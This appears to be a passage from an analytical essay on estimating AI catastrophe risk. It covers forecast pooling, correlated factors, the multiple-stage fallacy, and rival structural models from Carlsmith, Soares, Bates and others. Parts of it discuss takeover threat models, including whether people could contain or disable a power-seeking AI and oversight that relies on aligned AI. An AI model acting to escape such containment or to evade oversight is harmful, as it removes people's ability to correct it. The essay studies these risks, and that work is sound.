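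Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which gives 9.2% and 91%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 9.1% before the evidence and 50% after it. Multiplying the odds of the pooled 9.1% by ten also gives 50%, so the group gets the same answer whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 25.5%, which updates to 77%, but updating first gives 50%.

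The arithmetic mean is correct, however, if exactly one of the two forecasters has the right model of the world and we start with no idea which. The evidence then also helps us judge which forecaster is right. The one who said 50% had given this evidence a much higher probability, so their forecast should now get about 83% of the weight. The weighted average of the updated forecasts is 77%, the same result as updating the original mean. The researcher quoted in the comments makes the same exception, recommending the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions can't all be true.

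The case for pooling with the geometric mean of odds applies to forecasts that people actually made. For the survey's overall question, that gives 23.2%. Applied to each step, it gives 18.7%. The synthetic estimates are combinations of different people's answers, and evidence that the method works for real forecasts doesn't show that it works for these. (Multiplying each respondent's own six answers also gives a much lower figure than asking the same people directly.)

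The tests of accuracy may not help much with small risks either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. Distinguishing them reliably by a standard scoring method would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, because their forecasts differ only for events with a probability below 1%. The same problem presumably applies to comparing methods of averaging, so good performance on ordinary questions doesn't show which method is best for small probabilities.

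The arithmetic mean is the right choice for betting. A commenter on Bates's essay described a game with two coins in which the player loses if either lands tails. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player considers both equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, for an average of 25%.

Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. If 1,000 people each play once with a new pair of coins, about 250 will win a total of $20,000 and the other 750 will lose a total of $15,000, so the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0985, or a probability of about 9%. (The comment gives 9.85%, which is the odds not converted to a probability.) At 9%, the bet would appear to lose $11 on average, and the player would wrongly turn it down.

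Standard scoring rules also favour the arithmetic mean. A forecaster who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49% gets the best expected score by reporting 25%. Bates suggested that a scoring rule might justify the geometric mean of odds, but later withdrew the remark.

Funding a project is like placing a bet, because its expected effect depends on the arithmetic mean of each factor. Suppose the funder in the running example replaces the distribution for p with the one from the essay and keeps the other factors the same. With the arithmetic mean of 9.65%, the programme lowers the risk by about 16 in a million, at a cost of $64 million per basis point. With 1.6%, the reduction appears to be 2.6 in a million and the cost about $390 million per basis point. A funder with a threshold of $100 million per basis point would accept the programme using 9.65% and reject it using 1.6%,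 although both figures come from the same distribution.

The commenter who proposed the coin game suggested using both averages by pooling different people's estimates of each factor with the geometric mean of odds, putting a distribution around each pooled value, multiplying the distributions, and acting on the arithmetic mean of the result. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide how wide the distributions should be. If they are narrow, the survey estimates give a result close to 18.7%, well above either average of the synthetic estimates.

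Bates still weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean. More importantly, in Bates's view, any single average hides the distribution, and funders should plan for low-risk and high-risk worlds separately.

### What a distribution of probabilities adds

Some commenters doubted that a distribution of probabilities means anything beyond its average. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and a 60% chance that the candidate has a 45% chance, then they think the candidate has a 55% chance overall. The intermediate numbers may help with the calculation, but they combine into a single probability. Similarly, if a coin toss decides whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

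The comparison with the Drake equation also fails here. The chance of an empty galaxy depends on the whole distribution, but the six-step model estimates the probability of the catastrophe itself, so the mean is enough to tell how likely the catastrophe is.

Bates replied with an example about a house buyer who learns that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A local builder then explains that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% annual chance, while the others have a 1% chance. The overall risk is still about 10% if Smith wired 18% of the houses, but the buyer now has a reason to find out who did the wiring. An owner with safe wiring can save money on insurance, and an owner with Smith's wiring should replace it or sell.

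Suppose a fire costs $300,000, and rewiring a dangerous house costs $40,000 and lowers its risk to 1%. Over one year, an owner who knows only the 10% figure should leave the wiring alone and expect to lose $30,000. An owner who can check the wiring first would replace it only if Smith had installed it, which lowers the expected cost to about $10,000. Checking is therefore worth up to $20,000, but it would be worth nothing if every house had the same 10% risk.

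For AI risk, Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. In a high-risk world, it could be worth giving up a large part of AI's economic benefits to prevent a catastrophe, whereas in a low-risk world, governments could treat the risk more like that of a natural pandemic. Bates thinks the most useful question to investigate is whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power, because the answers to it accounted for much of the difference between the low-risk and high-risk results.

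The house example supports investigation only if there is something to discover, and the survey doesn't show whether there is. One commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The first thinks something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide the outcome. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. The second respondent could learn a great deal from research, but the first would learn nothing until 2040. A survey that asks for one number records the same answer from both. The finding that half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3% therefore mainly reflects how respondents' answers vary, and nobody can check which world is ours the way an electrician can inspect a house.

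Even a real split between low-risk and high-risk worlds doesn't by itself make a project more or less valuable. Another commenter illustrated this with urns. Suppose you choose one of two urns at random and draw a ball from it, with an overall 10% chance that the ball is dangerous. The urns could have similar risks, such as 9.9% and 10.1%, or very different ones, such as 0.1% and 99.1%. In the second case, the choice of urn almost settles the outcome, but that doesn't by itself mean safety work is nearly useless.

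That conclusion assumes that the work can affect only which urn is drawn. The table shows how much two invented projects would reduce the overall risk, in percentage points. The first shifts one percentage point of probability from the more dangerous urn to the safer one. The second changes the contents of both urns so that the odds of drawing a dangerous ball fall by a tenth.

| Risks in the two urns | Chance of each urn | Project that affects the choice of urn | Project that affects the draw |
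|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 10.1% | 50%, 50% | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 1% and 19% | 50%, 50% | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% and 99.1% | 90%, 10% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The overall risk is 10% in every row, but which project is better differs between rows. A distribution helps a funder compare projects when it separates what a project can change from what it can't.

The survey's distribution doesn't clearly show whether the uncertainty is about a fixed technical fact or about who will build AGI. Suppose three-quarters of respondents were almost certain that aligned AGI would be much harder to build than misaligned AGI, and the rest were almost certain that it wouldn't. That split might reflect uncertainty about a fixed technical fact, in which case safety work could do little about this step. But it might also reflect uncertainty about who will build AGI. A few well-funded companies with alignment teams might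 find the problem easy, while many smaller developers would find it almost impossible. Policies that affect who can build AGI could then change which of these two situations comes about.

The running example avoids the problem by assuming that the programme removes the same expected share of the risk at every risk level. Under that assumption, a p that is certainly 10% gives the same expected reduction as a p that is either 0.1% or 99.1% with a mean of 10%. If the programme works better when the risk is low than when it is high, the mean of p is no longer enough to calculate the expected reduction.

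## How correlated factors change the result

If the programme works better when the risk is low, p and the other factors are *correlated*, meaning that learning one of them changes what to expect of another. The product-of-means rule then needs a correction. For any two factors X and Y,

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + Cov(X, Y)

The *covariance* of two factors, Cov(X, Y), is the average product of their deviations from their means (each factor's value minus its mean). It is positive when the two factors tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

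In the earlier two-value case, p was 2% or 8%, f was 5% or 15%, and the product averaged 0.5% because the two were independent. If the 8% always comes with the 15%, the possible products are 0.1% and 1.2%, which average 0.65%. If the 8% always comes with the 5%, the products are 0.4% and 0.3%, which average 0.35%. The means of p and f are the same in all three cases.

### Correlation between lognormal factors

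For lognormal factors, the convenient measure is ρ, the correlation between their logarithms, which runs from −1 to 1. The squared log-spread of the product of two such factors is σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. The mean is the median times the exponential of half that amount, so the correlation multiplies the mean by

exp(ρσ₁σ₂)

Correlation doesn't change the median, because it widens or narrows the bell curve of the logarithms without moving its centre. With more than two factors, the estimator sums ρσ₁σ₂ over every pair before taking the exponential.

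In the running example, the most worrying correlation is between p and w. The risk is probably high in worlds where the technical problems are hard, and $10 million buys less progress on a hard problem. A ρ of −0.5 would be a fairly strong correlation. An estimator who assumed it and then learned that p was 20%, not 5%, would cut the median estimate for w from 0.1% to about 0.04%. This correlation multiplies the programme's mean by exp(−0.5 × 0.98 × 1.40) ≈ 0.50.

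The correlation could also be positive. If the risk is high mainly because few people work on the problem, an extra $10 million adds more than it would if many people already did. A ρ of +0.5 doubles the mean.

| Correlation (ρ) | 90% interval, times either side of the median | Mean reduction, in a million | Cost per basis point at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 13 | $77 million |
| −0.5 between p and w | 17 | 6.6 | $152 million |
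| +0.5 between p and w | 51 | 26 | $39 million |
| +0.5 between every pair | 194 | 253 | $4 million |
| +1 between every pair | 750 | 4,930 | $0.2 million |

The median is 1.5 in a million in every row. A funder with a threshold of $100 million per basis point would accept the programme if the factors were independent and reject it if p and w had a correlation of −0.5. Weak correlations also matter when there are many of them, since a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of factors would raise the mean by about 80%.

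The means in the last two rows are implausibly high because they depend heavily on draws in which a share exceeds 100%. Capping each factor at 100% lowers the mean of 253 in a million to about 127, which is still about ten times the capped mean for independent factors. With perfect correlation, capping lowers the mean from 4,930 to about 550 in a million. The range of 750 times either side is far too wide for independent factors, but it is correct if all four factors are at the same extreme at once.

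The correlation between the factors themselves differs from the correlation between their logarithms. *Copula-based deviation measure of cointegrated financial assets* (2023) lists as a drawback of the correlation coefficient that it changes under non-linear transformations, and taking logarithms is one. A ρ of −0.5 between the logarithms of p and w corresponds to a correlation of only −0.16 between p and w. The strongest possible negative correlation between p and w is −0.24, so an estimator who entered −0.5 into a program that expected the correlation between the factors themselves would be specifying an impossible value.

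*An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) gives a more extreme case, with two lognormal quantities whose logarithms have standard deviations 1 and σ. As σ grows, their highest and lowest possible correlations both approach zero. At σ = 4, the correlation is about 0.014 even if one quantity always rises when the other does. A correlation near zero between very skewed factors is therefore poor evidence that they are independent.

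### Correlation in people's estimates

Synthetic estimates ignore correlation by design, because they take each factor from a different person. A commenter on Bates's essay about the probability of AI catastrophe showed how much this can matter. In the commenter's example, Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, for an overall figure of one in a million, and Bjorn gives each step 99%, for an overall figure of 94%. Their overall figures average 47%, but if a simulation draws each answer at random from one of the two, the products average only 2.6%. More than half of that 2.6% comes from the one draw in 64 that takes all six answers from Bjorn.

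If we think Aida and Bjorn are equally likely to be right, the correct probability is 47%, and going through the steps one at a time gives the same answer. The first step has a probability of 54.5%, the average of Aida's 10% and Bjorn's 99%. If it happens, the probability that Bjorn is right rises from 50% to 91%, and the probability of the second step is then also about 91%. The simulation leaves every step at 54.5%, as though the first step were no evidence about who understands the situation better.

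Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method, and had already warned in the essay that it was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". But in the two-person case, Bates preferred 0.4%, the geometric mean of the odds of the two overall estimates, because the arithmetic mean of 47% doesn't show how low Aida's estimate is. This disagreement is about which average to use, and a funder needs the arithmetic mean.

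Bates gave two replies about the survey itself. The first was a table of the correlations between answers to different questions. It showed more statistically significant correlations than chance would produce, and more positive ones than negative, but most involved the question of whether aligned AGI would be much harder to build. Bates concluded that treating the answers as independent was reasonable. The second reply was that merging closely related steps, which reduced their number from six to four, made very low risks somewhat less common but barely changed the geometric mean of odds.

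The table could leave many correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 unmarked, because with 42 respondents a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at the usual level. Six questions make 15 pairs, so these small correlations could together raise the mean a good deal. Another commenter suggested a more direct test, and Bates ran it by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic estimates.

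| How the six answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn from different respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Missing answers make the comparison slightly inexact, but the gap is large. Bates estimated that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, and thought this was too much to ignore but not enough to invalidate the approach. The difference matters to a funder because, with a mean of 17.3% for p and the other factors unchanged and independent, the programme in the running example costs about $36 million per basis point, compared with $64 million at 9.65%.

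The very low answers also came from fewer people than chance would suggest. The survey's 19 answers below 10% came from ten of the 42 respondents, three of whom gave three or four each. If these answers had fallen at random among the respondents, about 16 people would have given at least one, and the chance of anyone giving three or more would have been about one in four.

Whether to keep this correlation depends on its source. It may reflect real links between the factors. For example, Bates suggests that AI developers might succeed by copying human brains in software, which would affect both when AGI arrives and how easy it is to align. More generally, someone may give low answers to several questions because they expect a slow and cautious path to AGI. If such people are right about one step, they are probably right about the others, and 17.3% is the better summary.

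But the correlation may also reflect temperament. If all 42 people had the same evidence and some were just gloomier than others, averaging the answers to each question would cancel out much of the gloom, and the product of those averages, near 9.7%, would be a better estimate.

The survey doesn't show how much of each there is. One way to find out would be to check whether people who were right about the early steps are also right about later ones. Events since 2022 have mostly settled the question about incentives to build AGI, but that doesn't help much because almost everyone had already answered yes.

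### When the risk affects what work can achieve

Safety work can have the most effect when the risk is neither very high nor very low, a pattern that a simple correlation may not capture. Suppose safety research has to reach some unknown standard to prevent a catastrophe. If the research is almost certainly far below or far above that standard, a small improvement is unlikely to make the difference. An improvement helps most when the research is close to the standard.

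A common way to represent this is an S-shaped success curve, on which equal improvements in the research multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. The probability of catastrophe is

p = 1/(1 + eˣ)

where x is the logarithm of the odds of success. A small improvement d in x lowers the probability of catastrophe by about p(1 − p) × d. The slope p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the risk is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.0099 when it is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore removes about 25 times as much absolute risk in the middle of the curve as near either end.

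Holden Karnofsky argues in *Success without dignity* that we are somewhere in the middle of the curve, where things "could really go lots of different ways" and extra effort is most valuable. Pessimists would place us near the bottom. Some researchers measure progress by the change in log odds because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on that change. If a breakthrough lowers an optimist's estimate from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%, it roughly halves the odds of catastrophe for both. But the absolute reduction is ten percentage points for the optimist and only one for the pessimist, and that difference matters to a funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe.

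No single correlation coefficient can describe this curve. If the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 50% or 99%, it completely determines the absolute reduction, but the correlation between them is zero because the reduction is the same at 1% and 99%. The average slope across the three values is 0.09, while an estimator who used the mean risk of 50% would get 0.25 and overstate the benefit almost threefold.

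The lognormal formula doesn't fit the curve either, since it assumes that each doubling of p changes the expected value of the other factor by the same percentage. On the S-shaped curve, the relative reduction in risk is proportional to 1 − p. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% lowers the relative reduction by about 1%, but doubling it from 45% to 90% lowers the relative reduction by more than 80%.

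The curve therefore matters more when the estimator gives more weight to very high risks. In the running example, p probably lies between 1% and 25%, where 1 − p changes little. If we keep the programme's relative effect the same at a risk of 5% and let it vary along the curve at other risks, the mean reduction falls by only about 15%. The correction would be much larger for someone who thinks catastrophe is either nearly certain or very unlikely.

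The curve also affects which projects a funder should choose. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a research portfolio meant to cover scenarios in which safety is anywhere from easy to extremely hard. In the example where the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 50% or 99%, if work shifts the log odds equally in all three worlds, 93% of its expected benefit comes from the 50% world. A funder would need a special reason to pay for work that helps only in the 1% or 99% worlds, such as evidence that it shifts the odds there by far more.

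Other correlations raise the mean. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that if a catastrophe is likely without any safety effort, effort has more risk to remove. Multiplying by p already accounts for this if the programme removes the same share of the risk, whatever its size. But that share may also rise with the risk.

Suppose a programme works on a problem that contributes either 1 or 18 percentage points of risk, with equal probability, while other causes always contribute 2. Solving the problem removes a third of the risk when the total is 3% and nine-tenths when the total is 20%. The average amount removed is 9.5 percentage points, but multiplying the mean total risk (11.5%) by the mean share removed (62%) gives only 7.1.

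### The risk and the value of the future

Another dependence appears when estimators count future generations. They multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, and that value depends on how likely humanity is to survive later dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think the risk is very high therefore overestimate the benefit of reducing it.

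Thorstad's simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

which is four centuries' worth if r is 20% and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%. Now consider an action that lowers this century's risk by a fraction x and leaves later risks alone. It adds xr to the chance of surviving this century. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus the value of everything after it, which comes to v/r in total. Multiplying xr by v/r gives xv, so r cancels out. Halving the risk this century is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk was 20% or 2%. An absolute reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high, since each point is worth 0.01v/r.

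Treating r and the value of survival as independent would be a serious mistake in this model. Let r be either 20% or 0.2%, with equal probability, so that surviving the century is worth either 5v or 500v. A relative risk reduction of 1% is worth 0.01v in both cases. But multiplying the mean risk of 10.1% by 1% and by the mean value of survival, 252.5v, gives 0.255v, about 25 times too much. Thorstad finds that if later centuries are more valuable than this one, the same reduction is worth more overall, but a high r sharply lowers its value.

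The result depends on the risk staying high. Many people who worry about extinction think that we live in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will give way to lasting safety if we survive it. If it lasts N centuries, most of the benefit of reducing this century's risk comes from

x × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × the value of a safe future

When N is 1, the last part of the expression in r disappears, and the estimator can simply multiply the reduction in risk by the value of a safe future. If the period is longer, surviving this century does less to secure that future. Thorstad finds that if risk is 20% per century during the period and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% relative reduction is worth 16 centuries of human existence when the period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century when it lasts 20.

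Thorstad considers three arguments for expecting the danger to pass, including that humanity will grow wiser and that richer societies will spend more on safety, and finds none of them strong enough. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage other risks. That argument is probably the most important one for estimates of AI risk. Thorstad's objection is strong if AI is only one of a long series of dangers, but if a good outcome from AI would make later centuries much safer, N could be 1 and the objection would lose most of its force. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to risks that change over time and effects that last for different periods, so an estimator can see how much the result depends on these assumptions.

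None of this affects the $93 per life in the running example, which counts only people alive today. But anyone who multiplies the same 13 in a million risk reduction by an estimate of all future lives should use the number of lives they would expect in worlds where the risk from AI was high, since those worlds contribute most to the reduction.

### Ways of modelling dependence

The same idea gives the simplest correction for all the factors. The mean of p × w is the mean of p times a weighted average of w, with each possible world weighted by its p. That weighted average is what an estimator should expect w to be after learning that a catastrophe would happen without the programme. In the running example, with a ρ of −0.5 between p and w, it is 0.13% instead of 0.27%. Estimating f, w and c jointly, on the assumption that a catastrophe would happen without the programme, gives the correct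 mean without using ρ. However, people may find it hard to imagine worlds where that assumption holds, especially if they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

To get a range as well as a mean, the simulation has to draw the factors jointly. When several people have supplied estimates, the easiest method is to pick one person in each round and take every factor from them, as Murray and colleagues do in their model of risks from AI. This method gives the 47% in the Aida and Bjorn example and corresponds to the 17.3% in Bates's survey. It also avoids combining answers that rest on incompatible assumptions. But it preserves differences in temperament along with real disagreements about the world, and it captures only the correlation between people. If one expert believes that p and w are linked but gives a separate range for each, the draws from those ranges are still independent.

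A *copula* specifies how several quantities vary together without changing the distribution of each one. For p and w, the program can draw two correlated standard scores from a bell curve, convert them to percentiles, and take the values of p and w at those percentiles. When the factors are lognormal, this *Gaussian copula* reproduces the exp(ρσ₁σ₂) formula. It also works for beta distributions and factors with caps.

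Many different copulas fit the same distributions and correlation. *Radical Complexity* (2021) criticises financial modellers for choosing whichever copula fits best, whether or not it makes intuitive sense, and notes that banks used Gaussian copulas to price bundles of debt before the 2008 crisis. Estimators of AI risk have no data to fit, so they have to guess the copula too.

That guess can matter a great deal because the mean depends so much on the tail. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) studies quantities that share a tail event that an overall measure of dependence can miss. In the running example, suppose p and w are unrelated except that whenever one is in its top 1%, the other is too. Their rank correlation is only about 0.03, which almost anyone would round to zero, yet the programme's mean rises by a factor of about 2.3, as much as it would with a ρ of 0.6 in the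 lognormal formula.

Correlations between factors are easier to see and question when a model includes their shared causes explicitly. Murray and colleagues recommend this approach when several steps depend on the same thing, as when an attacker's skill affects every stage of a cyberattack. The program first draws a value for the attacker's skill, then draws a value for each step given that skill. Murray and colleagues mention copulas for cases where nobody can identify the shared cause, but leave them out of their own model to keep it simple.

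In the running example, the shared cause could be how hard the problem is. The table gives each factor's mean in two equally likely scenarios.

| | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| w | 0.45% | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| p × w, in a million | 135 | 117 | 126 |

If p and w are independent within each scenario, the estimator can multiply their means in each one and average the two results. With the same f and c as before, this gives the programme a mean of about 7.6 in a million, whereas multiplying the overall averages of p and w would again give 13 in a million. A reader who disagrees can say what is wrong with the hard scenario, which is easier than arguing about whether ρ should be −0.3 or −0.5.

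Such a model still includes only the links its builders put in. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no link between the number of attackers and each attacker's chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. If 10 attackers with a 2% chance each and 30 attackers with a 6% chance each are equally likely, the expected number of successes is 1, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives 0.8.

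## When the product has the wrong factors

An estimate can also be wrong because of the factors chosen for it. Suppose someone splits the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps and, being unsure about all of them, gives each a probability of 50%. The product is 1.6%. With three steps and the same 50% for each, it would be 12.5%. Uncertainty about which factors belong in the formula and how they combine is called *structural uncertainty*, and widening the ranges for the existing factors doesn't capture it.

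The two answers can't both be right. Merging six steps into three pairs doesn't change the probability of the catastrophe, so someone who gives each step 50% should give each pair 25%, which again comes to 1.6%. A person who answers 50% in both versions is reacting to how the question is divided. Asking for both versions and comparing the products is an easy way to detect this.

The running example could go wrong in the same way. Its factor f, the share of the risk that a solution would remove, should already allow for AI companies ignoring that solution. If a cautious reviewer added a separate factor of 50% for adoption, they would count the same doubt twice and halve the programme's mean from 13 to 6.5 in a million. As in the Drake equation, an extra factor that can't exceed 100% can only lower the product, so such mistakes don't cancel out.

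### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls the general problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, from an initial free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and put his chance at each at 50% or less. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

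One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was too low, but the 50% for each of the last two stages is more clearly a mistake, because a candidate who has survived four is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate who would pass each stage 95% of the time, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one who would pass each 45% of the time. He would then have a 50% chance of passing the first stage, as Silver estimated, but about an 8% chance of passing all six. After passing four, he would have a 68% chance of passing the other two.

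People find it hard to change their minds this much about an event they are only imagining. They also avoid extreme probabilities. The markets' 75% implied roughly 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other, and anyone offering those figures without a market to back them would have sounded overconfident. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he didn't need to pass the sixth.

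Multiplying probabilities is exact if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened and the list covers every route. The faults are in the list and the inputs, where an estimator can look for them. Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should estimate probabilities this way, which he calls "a doomed methodology", therefore seems too strong.

### Soares's objection to Carlsmith's steps

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, worried that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was a product of his method. Carlsmith had also published a three-step version of his argument, which came to about 5% too. Soares noted that 5% lies between the 1.6% and 12.5% that people reach by being "reasonably uncertain" about six steps or three, giving each a 50% chance.

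Someone whose answers drifted towards 50% would have got a much higher product from three steps than from six. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's answers was about 61% in the six-step version and 37% in the three-step one, which suggests that he kept the two consistent. Both products could still be too low for the same reason.

Soares's own answers to the three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He guessed that the six-step version would give him a lower total, tried it and got 69%. He took the eight-point drop as a sign that he, too, hadn't raised the later probabilities enough. But the drop is much smaller than the gap between 5% and 77%, so the number of steps explains little of their disagreement, which is mostly about AI itself.

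Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In his view, every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and the modeller should choose steps that show it without adding to it. If one cause links several steps, the modeller should make that cause a separate step. In Silver's forecast, this step would be whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, with a separate allowance for the chance that he won without being one. The split into a strong and a weak candidate does roughly this.

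He was considering raising his probability that AI disempowers humanity once it has done a trillion dollars of damage, because the two outcomes seemed more closely linked than he had assumed. But he doubted that routes missing from his six steps made up as much as half of the risk.

### When survival is the conjunction

The same habits can overstate the risk. Soares sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% risk. These weren't his own estimates. He wanted to show how much the result depends on which outcome the estimator treats as requiring every condition to hold.

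The table shows the result when an estimator answers 50% to every question.

| Structure | Steps | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs every step | 6 | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe needs every step | 3 | 12.5% |
| Survival needs every step | 3 | 87.5% |
| Survival needs every step | 6 | 98.4% |

Rewording the questions doesn't help. Carlsmith had also presented his argument in a positive form, in which he asked how likely each step was to fail. Soares pointed out that in this version humanity survives if any one of six things goes right, so answering 50% to every question still gives a 1.6% risk.

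Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three of the survival argument's conditions. If it has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one is missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%, and the risk falls from 77.5% to about 54%. Leaving out a route to survival overstates the risk, while leaving out a route to catastrophe understates it.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that most possible outcomes are catastrophic, and he puts the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes above 90%. Bates, whose survey essay had relied on Carlsmith's steps, called this reversal an excellent point but wished that Soares had put a probability on each of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Bates had searched three forums for formal models of AI risk and found only Carlsmith's. He asked people who disagree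 with a model's structure to set out their own, because he thought one well-specified model was worth hundreds of posts that hint at the same idea. His request is fair, because a funder who hears only that the steps are wrong has reason to distrust the estimate but doesn't know whether to raise or lower it, or by how much.

### Letting alignment and catastrophe arrive in either order

Bates answered the request himself in a second essay. He argued that Carlsmith's model is like a hurdles race with one runner, because it covers only whether AI gets over every hurdle on the way to a catastrophe, when something else may finish first. In Bates's model, the outcome depends on which of three runners finishes first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war or pandemic.

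He simulated the race thousands of times with dates drawn from his 2022 survey. He held the probability of each step at its mean, so that any change in the result would come from the structure. The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The median respondent expected alignment in 2060, a few years after the median date for a catastrophe. In a model that uses only those medians, alignment always arrives just too late. Suppose instead that a catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and alignment in 2045, 2060 or 2075. The median date for a catastrophe is still earlier, but alignment comes first in three of the nine possible combinations. As with the empty galaxy, the result depends on whether a quantity crosses a threshold, so the spread of the dates matters as well as their averages.

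A third may be too much. Some of the lost probability went to other disasters, so humanity's total risk fell by less. Bates also assumed that alignment arrives in one step and removes the risk completely, which he acknowledged may be unrealistic. And some respondents had probably allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which case including the race counts that possibility twice.

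Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in Bates's model, because it left more time to solve alignment. Allowing for alignment to be solved either before or after AGI is invented makes much less difference for people who expect a catastrophe soon. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, so this allowance would probably reduce the risk estimate by less if the dates were collected today.

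### Multiplying the chances that barriers fail

A 2025 exchange among philosophers produced another rival model. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity could survive:

- scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us;
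- people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail, so the risk is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each barrier has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each barrier a 10% chance of holding gets a risk of 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. The pessimist thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist does, so their risk estimates differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561.

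Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must be more than 75% sure that at least one of the last two barriers would hold if it did, to put the risk below 5%. Their estimates cover a few thousand years and count a drastic loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070.

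Although this model starts from survival, catastrophe still requires every barrier to fail, so middling probabilities still push the estimated risk down. Omitting a barrier pushes it up. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung argues that multiplying the barriers' chances of failure gives an upper bound on the risk, because the list may omit ways to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to a catastrophe gives a lower bound, because that list may omit ways to be destroyed. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

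In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons not to, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend stays away, the reason will probably be on the list. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because people have seen many friends miss parties but lack comparable experience with AI. Both bounds also depend on good inputs. If each of the four barriers has a 90% chance of failing, an estimator who answers 50% each time will report an upper bound of 6.25% when the risk is 66%.

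In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) questions linear models of this kind, in which each barrier works separately and in sequence. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of the chance that oversight works comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. If alignment fails, the chance that oversight works then drops from 50% to 25%, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If instead a third of the original 50% relies on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the total risk is 10.4%.

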